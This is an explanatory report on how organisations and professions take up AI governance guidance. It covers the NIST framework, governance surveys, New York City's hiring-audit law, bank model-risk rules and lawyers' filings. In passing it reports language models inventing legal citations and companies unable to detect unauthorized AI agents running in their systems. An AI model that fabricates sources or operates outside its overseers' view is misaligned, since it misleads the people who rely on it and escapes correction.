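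In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A year later, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) still used version 1.0, the original 2023 text.

### From a recommendation to a task

One of the 72 outcomes, Manage 2.4, is for an organization to have a working way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that isn't behaving as intended, and for staff to know whose job that is. Suppose a mid-sized lender gives its underwriters, the staff who decide on loan applications, an AI assistant that summarizes each applicant's file. The lender might turn the recommendation into this invented task:

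Every Monday, Priya Nair, who manages the underwriting team, picks 20 of the previous week's summaries at random and compares them with the full files. If three or more leave out a fact that could have changed the decision, she switches the assistant off for her team and tells the chief risk officer the same day.

NIST doesn't specify the 20 summaries or the threshold of three, and it couldn't sensibly set the same numbers for lenders, hospitals and shops, so somebody at the lender has to choose them. With these numbers, if the assistant left out an important fact in 10% of its summaries, Nair would find three or more bad ones in only about a third of weeks. The lender also has to give her time for the check and permission to switch off a tool that other managers may want to keep.

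A less careful lender that only copied the recommendation into its policy would give the same answer in a survey about AI policies.

### Surveys of awareness and adoption

No government survey appears to count the companies that follow the framework. The national hospital survey comes closest, since it covers testing and monitoring, but it is limited to one industry.

Academic surveys mostly concern "responsible AI," industry's usual name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI systems. Deng and colleagues review this research in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. In a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a similar survey from 2019, though the two samples differed. Also in 2024, Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who broadly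 agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies. But the companies struggled to apply the guidelines that big technology firms publish, largely because those guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system.

There is less evidence on the NIST framework itself. Simons and Broniatowski cite Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies as a sign that companies that know about the framework often don't adopt it.

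### EY's survey of large companies

The most recent figures on what companies do come from consultancies. In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the 202 respondents, who worked at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, said their company had a formal AI governance policy. But 26% said their company could not detect unauthorized AI agents running in its own systems. At least 24% of the companies must therefore have had a policy that they couldn't enforce against agents they couldn't detect.

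Ninety-one percent of the companies were testing or using agents, and about half of those had not updated their governance to cover the risks. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of respondents knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. That figure includes only the cases respondents knew about, so the true share could be higher. But it also counts a company that skipped one review in three years the same as one that skips reviews every month.

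Other surveys give very different impressions, depending on the question and the sample. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* describes a survey by PEX Network, which covers business transformation. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describe two larger surveys that asked stricter questions.

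| Survey | Respondents | What they said their organization had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| PEX Network | More than 200 professionals | An AI governance policy | 43% |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 3,235 business leaders | Mature governance for AI agents | 21% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of its agents | 6% |

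Each row of the table comes from a different group of respondents, so the drop from one row to the next doesn't measure how many companies write a policy but fail to control their agents. The first two rows show how much this matters. EY surveyed only very large companies, which usually have legal and compliance departments to write policies.

### Why consultancy surveys are weak evidence

EY sells the kind of oversight that its survey suggests companies lack. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey results on EY's page for assurance services, in which EY reviews a client's systems and controls. McLain leads EY's work on AI technology risk in the Americas. EY therefore has a reason to choose questions that reveal a need for help, though this doesn't make the figures false.

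A consultancy can also measure companies against its own framework. EY (2025) reported in June that only a third of companies had the protocols to meet every part of its responsible AI framework. A company with sensible controls could fall short just because it organized them differently.

Executives may not know the answers, either. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. Someone who can't identify the right control can't reliably say whether the company has it. EY (2026) reported in March that 52% of department-level AI projects at technology companies had no formal approval or oversight. Even well-informed executives can only guess at that share, because unapproved projects are unlikely to appear on an official list.

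Small changes in wording can matter as much as the sample. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, 78% of US business leaders lacked "full confidence" that their organization would pass an outside audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton's own report, *The AI proof gap* (2026), uses "strong confidence" instead. An executive who is 90% sure of passing has strong but not full confidence, so a lack of "full confidence" is a much smaller problem.

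EY's September survey is still useful because its most important answers embarrass the executives who gave them. Executives have a reason to exaggerate their policies but little reason to invent a bypassed review or an inability to find rogue agents, so the 47% and 26% figures are more believable than the 98%. Both figures are imprecise, however. Even if EY had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the 47% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction.

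### What researchers have seen inside companies

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, involving people who work on AI in industry. In the early studies, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or transparency as part of their job. Testing a system for bias often depended on one motivated employee, or on someone raising the subject in what one study called "water cooler conversations." Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Two of the newer studies found practitioners building the NIST framework into their company's processes.

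The same review found that the obstacles had hardly changed. More than 120 of the studies described companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work, and more than 120 found that staff lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. An outside survey would probably record that team as having adopted fairness testing, even though the team carried it out poorly. Small companies struggled more than large ones because they were trying to survive and had no specialist team.

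These findings come mostly from what people told researchers. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the studies may overstate awareness. Most also cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and focus on people who build AI systems rather than those who buy them. Only nine included participants from Asia.

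### Staff who think the guidance doesn't concern them

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to study the people whom such research tends to miss. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and work at one technology organization in 2023. Its governance team provided templates and training and coached staff through them. The guidance reached the data scientists, but most ignored it. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template. One team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When asked about responsible AI concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

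Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories were part of the problem. Staff had heard about racial bias in hiring software so often that they thought a project without obvious links to race or gender was safe. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to write "sticky stories," short fictional accounts of harm that the employee's own system could cause. The tool favors harms that are concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software learns that a building's accessible elevator gets little use and keeps delaying its repairs, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

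To test the stories, the researchers recruited 29 practitioners, advertising the study as one about evaluating machine learning so that it wouldn't attract only enthusiasts. Each participant filled in two sections of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment for a project of their own, the first without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that a language model had written from a simple request.

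| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Ordinary stories made almost no difference, and some participants skimmed them or asked to copy them into the form. Participants who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as the other group and thought of more kinds of harm. One participant in the sticky-story group had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to software that writes code, but later accepted that the software might work worse on code with non-English comments.

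This experiment is better evidence than an interview because the researchers compared randomly assigned groups and recorded what people did. However, it covered only a single session of about an hour, with a researcher present. The number of harms listed on a form is also a doubtful measure of safety. A tool that selects for severity and surprise could lead a team to focus on a dramatic but unlikely accident and overlook a dull, common error. In the researchers' own checks, 89% of sticky stories were rated relevant, compared with 98% of ordinary ones.

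Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and only nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter data labeling and extra safety checks, while the three from the other group reported little change. People who had done something were probably more likely to answer, so the replies don't show how often the session changed anyone's work.

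### Activity without the authority to act

Even an employee who takes the guidance seriously may be unable to act on what it reveals. Simons and Broniatowski distinguish governance activity, such as writing policies, holding reviews and keeping dashboards, from governance that changes something. They argue that this activity matters only if news of a problem reaches someone with the authority to correct it and that person's decision gets back to the staff who carry it out.

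At the invented lender, Nair might find five bad summaries one Monday and record them in a spreadsheet. Her check protects applicants if she can switch the assistant off or quickly reach someone who can. But if the spreadsheet goes to a committee that meets every three months and never replies, the assistant stays in use unchanged, even though she has done everything in her job description.

Simons and Broniatowski explored this idea with simulated employees at a lender. They gave the language model GPT-5.5 the NIST framework and told it to answer as someone in one of four jobs. Each scenario involved either a model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant for underwriters, and one of three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff relying too heavily on the system. They collected five answers for each combination of job, system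 and problem, 120 in total, and a language model scored them.

All 120 answers received full marks for turning the framework into tasks that suited the job and for identifying who was responsible for what. The answers differed in whether those tasks led to a decision.

| Simulated job | Strong connection to someone with authority | Judged to produce useful governance |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executive for the whole company | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
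| Executive in charge of a business line | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Owner of the AI system | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 answers gave a convincing account of how the work would reduce risk, 17 of them for the scoring model and five for the assistant. A lender can test a scoring model's numbers against a threshold, but an assistant can influence an underwriter through what it emphasizes or leaves out, which is harder to monitor and correct. None of the 20 answers about overreliance on the assistant received full marks for reducing risk.

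None of this is evidence about real companies. The 120 answers came from one model, so they are less independent than interviews with 120 managers would be. The model may have written that middle managers lack authority because that is how people usually describe them. The scoring also makes the result less surprising, because only answers with a strong connection to authority could count as full successes, and the simulated executives started with more authority. Real managers' influence doesn't always match their job titles. Nair might phone the chief risk officer, or she might have the authority on paper and be afraid to use it.

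Simons and Broniatowski say that they did not set out to predict how real people would behave, and they recommend repeating the test with human teams. Their distinction is still a useful hypothesis, which a company could easily check by asking the people responsible for each AI system whether they are allowed to stop it, then looking for the last time anyone did. Neely similarly suggests that managers ask their own teams when an assurance review last changed a decision to deploy.

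### Whether ignoring the guidance is reasonable

Low adoption is a failure only if the guidance is worth following, and a manager could reasonably doubt that it is. The best-supported medical guidelines are based on trials of the treatments they recommend, but few practices in AI guidance have comparable evidence that they reduce harm. Deng and colleagues urge researchers to spend less time cataloguing problems and more time testing remedies in the field. Their review doesn't show that nothing works, because it left out studies that tested tools without involving practitioners, but it gives a manager little evidence to support a budget request.

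EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents in a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. Staff are also scarce, a problem that developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues rated as highly as poor documentation. A company that tried to follow all the available guidance would face NIST's 72 outcomes, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, its suppliers' policies and perhaps a consultant's framework. Much of this advice covers the same subjects in different words. More than 100 of the studies in the review also found that responsible AI policies, processes or tools were too abstract to apply to everyday work.

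A company might also adopt the guidance and gain nothing. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance," in which an organization satisfies a regulator with committees and paperwork but doesn't change what it does. They cite Lauren Edelman, who found this pattern in American companies' responses to anti-discrimination laws. If that is the likely result, spending the money on better engineers instead may be the safer choice.

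Consultancies reply that good governance pays for itself, but their evidence answers the objection poorly. EY (2025) found that companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth. Well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and selling, and revenue growth doesn't measure whether anyone avoided harm. EY's September 2026 survey is more relevant. It found that 92% of the organizations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This suggests the reviews had a practical effect, at least in the respondents' opinion. The survey doesn't show how serious the problems were, or whether ordinary testing would have found them.

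Some practices are worth adopting without a trial. A company can't fix or switch off an agent it doesn't know it has, so it makes sense to keep a list of AI systems and name someone who can stop each one. Both practices are also fairly cheap. The case for skipping a trial is weaker when a practice's benefit depends on how people respond to it, as with ethics training, long impact assessments and human review of every output. Those could easily waste time or create false confidence, as the surgical checklist may have done in Ontario.

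Nearly all the companies in EY's survey had written a policy, but almost half had then bypassed their own process to deploy faster. A few of those decisions may have been sensible, but wanting to deploy faster is different from judging that a safeguard doesn't work. The evidence doesn't suggest that most companies weighed the guidance and rejected it. Companies also rarely demand a randomized trial before they buy an AI product. In the survey, 36% had already had an AI incident with significant negative effects.

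The complaint about too many documents is partly about how they are presented, since one well-chosen task can satisfy several of them and NIST has published tables that match its framework to other standards. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST also connect each activity to the decision it should improve, the person who needs the information, and the corrections available to that person. A lender would find a page written that way more useful than another general framework.

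The skeptic is therefore right to resist adopting the whole framework for its own sake, but has a much weaker case for ignoring its most basic parts. Companies could collect their own evidence on the practices in between. The lender could introduce Nair's Monday check in a randomly chosen half of its branches and pay someone independent to examine a sample of loan decisions from every branch. After six months, it would know whether the check had reduced the number of decisions based on faulty summaries, and how many hours it had taken. Governments would benefit from such trials too, particularly before they require a practice, as New York City did with bias audits of hiring algorithms.

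## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A company that ignores NIST's framework faces no penalty. New York City went further with Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. In December 2025, state auditors called that enforcement ineffective.

### What employers have to do

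The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", which could include a program that ranks résumés, to hire or promote people in the city. But according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules count a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgment. Two companies using the same résumé ranker can therefore have different legal duties.

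An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance, as *Pramana* (2026) notes, and explain how to request another selection process. It doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

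The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

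Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under another law.

### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list consisting mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. They checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

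Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs and may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

The study doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to report what they decided. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing document.

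| What the employer may have done | Did it break the law? | Where the guidance was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Used no such tool | No | Nowhere |
| Used a tool without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | Reach |
| Decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it was wrong | Adoption, if it was wrong |
| Accepted that the law applies but not yet obtained an audit | Yes, if it was already using the tool | Adoption |
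| Obtained an audit and kept it private | Yes | Fidelity |
| Sent the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned | Nowhere |
| Posted the documents where people struggle to find them | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous | Fidelity |

Publicity would help employers that have never heard of the law, but it wouldn't stop others from hiding bad results. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that employers' decisions about whether they are covered matter a great deal. Some may have been right. But other companies had posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to put a tool outside the law.

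In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may well have advised this, since a published ratio of 0.7 could be used as evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but if it puts the chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine is at most about $5,500.

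Employers' federal legal risk has since changed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes the Trump administration's attack on the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without explicit intent to discriminate. If federal agencies no longer pursue such cases, employers have less reason to hide a low ratio but also less reason to fix the tool. Private lawsuits remain a risk. In an age discrimination case, a court allowed a nationwide group of applicants to proceed against the software vendor Workday, treating it as an agent of the employers that use its product.

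### How the city handled complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, the period the New York State Comptroller audited, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

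Routing calls correctly would probably not produce many more complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The notice is supposed to tell them about the tool, so an employer that skips it also makes a complaint less likely.

The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data, and how the companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether these were violations. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

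The department's choice of companies is just as troubling, because it took them from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. It therefore checked companies that were at least trying to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

In its response, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. But an agency that waits for complaints about something applicants can't see is unlikely to find such evidence. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without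 complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. They report that the law lets the department look for violations on its own initiative, while Wright and colleagues say it gives the department no such investigative powers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which suggests that limited staff and the department's priorities hindered enforcement more than the law did.

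### What has happened in 2026

The department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws in a speech before an October council hearing on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools now.

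In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department. The office would run a complaint portal, do public outreach and recommend enforcement actions. This would make complaining easier, but applicants would still need a reason to suspect that a tool had screened them. The department also has to divide its attention among hiring tools, hidden fees, personalized pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

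### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports by 31 organizations, some of them vendors. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped auditing, while others may have stopped using the tool.

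At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results differ partly because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so one low ratio could add an audit to the first share while barely changing the second.

Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Using similar extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true ratio could be below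 0.8 for 70% of the reported ratios. With a more realistic assumption about who the missing applicants were, the figure was 28%.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit can include few or none of the applicants to the company that posts it. That company can therefore post a reassuring figure even if the tool has an adverse impact on applicants for its own jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4 million applications screened by software from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, as federal guidelines require, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

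Some audits used invented data, which the law permits, because too few real applicants were available. At least one relied on scores from a random-number function. An applicant can't learn from such an audit how the tool treats real people.

### What the law did change

The law created a market for a new kind of audit. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that another firm, Eticas, built to automate much of the work. Automation could make audits cheaper, but it can't fill in the missing information about applicants.

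Some vendors began publishing audits themselves, although the law doesn't require them to. These audits could help employers compare products before buying, and they give vendors something to advertise. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version didn't state how many applicants were in each group. Vendors also had reasons to aim for a ratio of 0.8 before the law existed. pymetrics was already adjusting its models to reduce bias during the years Bommasani and colleagues studied, so high ratios in later audits don't show that the law made tools fairer.

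Some employers stopped using the tools, which may be the clearest change in their behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that this happened even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had excluded its New York jobs from the tools because of the law. The city rarely if ever imposed fines, but the threat of them may still have had some effect, much as mentioning fines did in the German website trial. We don't know whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

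Other states have copied only parts of the approach. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates but not to commission audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, which addresses the harm more directly but still depends on someone detecting the discrimination.

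### Bank examiners and models

American banks face a different kind of oversight for the statistical models they use to approve loans or detect fraud. Guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, set out how banks should test and manage these models. Although the guidance was not law, federal examiners who already supervised the banks could ask what models they used and look at the tests without waiting for a customer to complain.

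This arrangement largely avoids null compliance. A bank could still argue that a spreadsheet wasn't a "model," but an examiner could inspect it and disagree. In New York, an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its résumé ranker without anyone else knowing. Hospital accreditors also inspect in person, but the Joint Commission's inspectors don't yet check whether hospitals follow its AI guidance.

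The comparison doesn't prove that inspection makes models safer, since banks differ from other employers in many ways. Banks are also easier to inspect, because supervisors already have staff assigned to them. New York has far more employers, and most of those that use hiring tools rent them from vendors and can't see how the tools work.

### What a better law could and could not fix

New York could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to report each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if so, why the law does or doesn't cover it. Failing to report would then be a violation, and inspectors could check the answers. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency for publication in one place, which would make it harder to quietly replace or remove a bad result.

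The city could then inspect employers at random instead of starting with those that had published audits. No estimate of the violation rate exists now, and even 200 random inspections would produce one accurate to within about seven percentage points.

Other problems would remain under almost any mandate. A legislature has to define what it regulates, and some companies will arrange their work to fall just outside the definition. If a law requires a particular statistic, companies will produce it even if it describes the risk poorly. Stricter rules on pooling and missing data would improve the audits, but an impact ratio still wouldn't show whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly.

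Inspection also depends on what governments allow inspectors to do. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and two other bank regulators issued the same revision. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators: "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." According to KPMG (2026), examiners can still criticize a bank when poor management of its models is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

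The new guidance covers conventional AI models, such as those that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks manage the excluded systems. For now, an examiner who finds that a bank has barely tested its customer-service chatbot can't cite the model guidance and would have to connect the problem to an unsafe practice or a violation of law.

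## Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions, with plausible names, dates and page numbers. The guidance is to look up every citation an AI tool produces before filing it. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to check a brief, whereas an employer in New York can skip a bias audit without anyone noticing. The warning to check citations is among the best-known AI warnings in any profession, so it is a good test of whether guidance fails mainly because it doesn't reach people.

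### How lawyers heard the warning

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case remains the standard example, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) still introduces the subject with it. Willison wrote about the case at the time and expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

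Professional bodies and courts added their own warnings. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion says that managers of law firms "must establish clear policies" on these tools, as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. How much lawyers must check under the opinion depends on the tool and the task, which is looser than a rule to check everything. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a federal court in southern Texas issued a standing order cautioning all filers, with or without a lawyer, to check AI output. Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

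Professional discipline backs up these warnings. A lawyer who files a document in a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. If the certification is false, the judge can fine the lawyer, remove them from the case, or refer them to the state licensing body, which can suspend them. Employees risk much less when they ignore a company AI policy that nobody enforces.

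### What the best-known database shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

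On 12 October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). People who represent themselves don't take the bar association's courses or risk losing a license, so most of the American cases provide little evidence of how well guidance for lawyers works.

Langham (2026) used the same database to count sanctions.

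| Year | All US cases, to July 2026 (Langham) | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral | US cases involving a lawyer, to October 2026 (Vaquill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 | 58 | 21 | 361 |

Most of the lawyers work in small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 American cases decided by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small practices have fewer people to check a draft. But Pfefferkorn notes that they also dominate the American profession. They might therefore account for most of the cases even if lawyers at large firms were just as careless.

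The number of cases per quarter worldwide seems to have started falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise, because he seems to be still adding older decisions. His total grew by about 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases he had dated to the fourth quarter. There is no such fall in Britain. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counted 76 confirmed and suspected cases in early September, and Lee's list had reached 100 by 28 October.

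The mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Exposing a misdescribed real case takes longer than exposing an invented one, so part of the fall could reflect errors nobody caught.

### Whether sanctions have grown

The harshest sanctions have grown a lot since the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In June, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

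Typical sanctions are much milder. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who received a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. Vaquill found a median sanction of $3,000 among the 158 American lawyer cases with a recorded amount, which is less than the penalty in *Mata*.

Punishment doesn't seem to have become more likely either. Langham's figures imply that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the American cases from 2025 and 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may have been awaiting a decision on sanctions, and the totals include people without lawyers, who have no law license to lose.

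### A count without a denominator

Even a steep rise in cases wouldn't show that the guidance had failed, because more people are using AI and more people are looking for its mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from near zero in 2022. The exact share is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

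Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for fabricated citations. ABA Journal reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for them but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and fail to check 5% of them. The next year they file 50,000 and fail to check 2%. The number of unchecked briefs doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though lawyers have become more careful.

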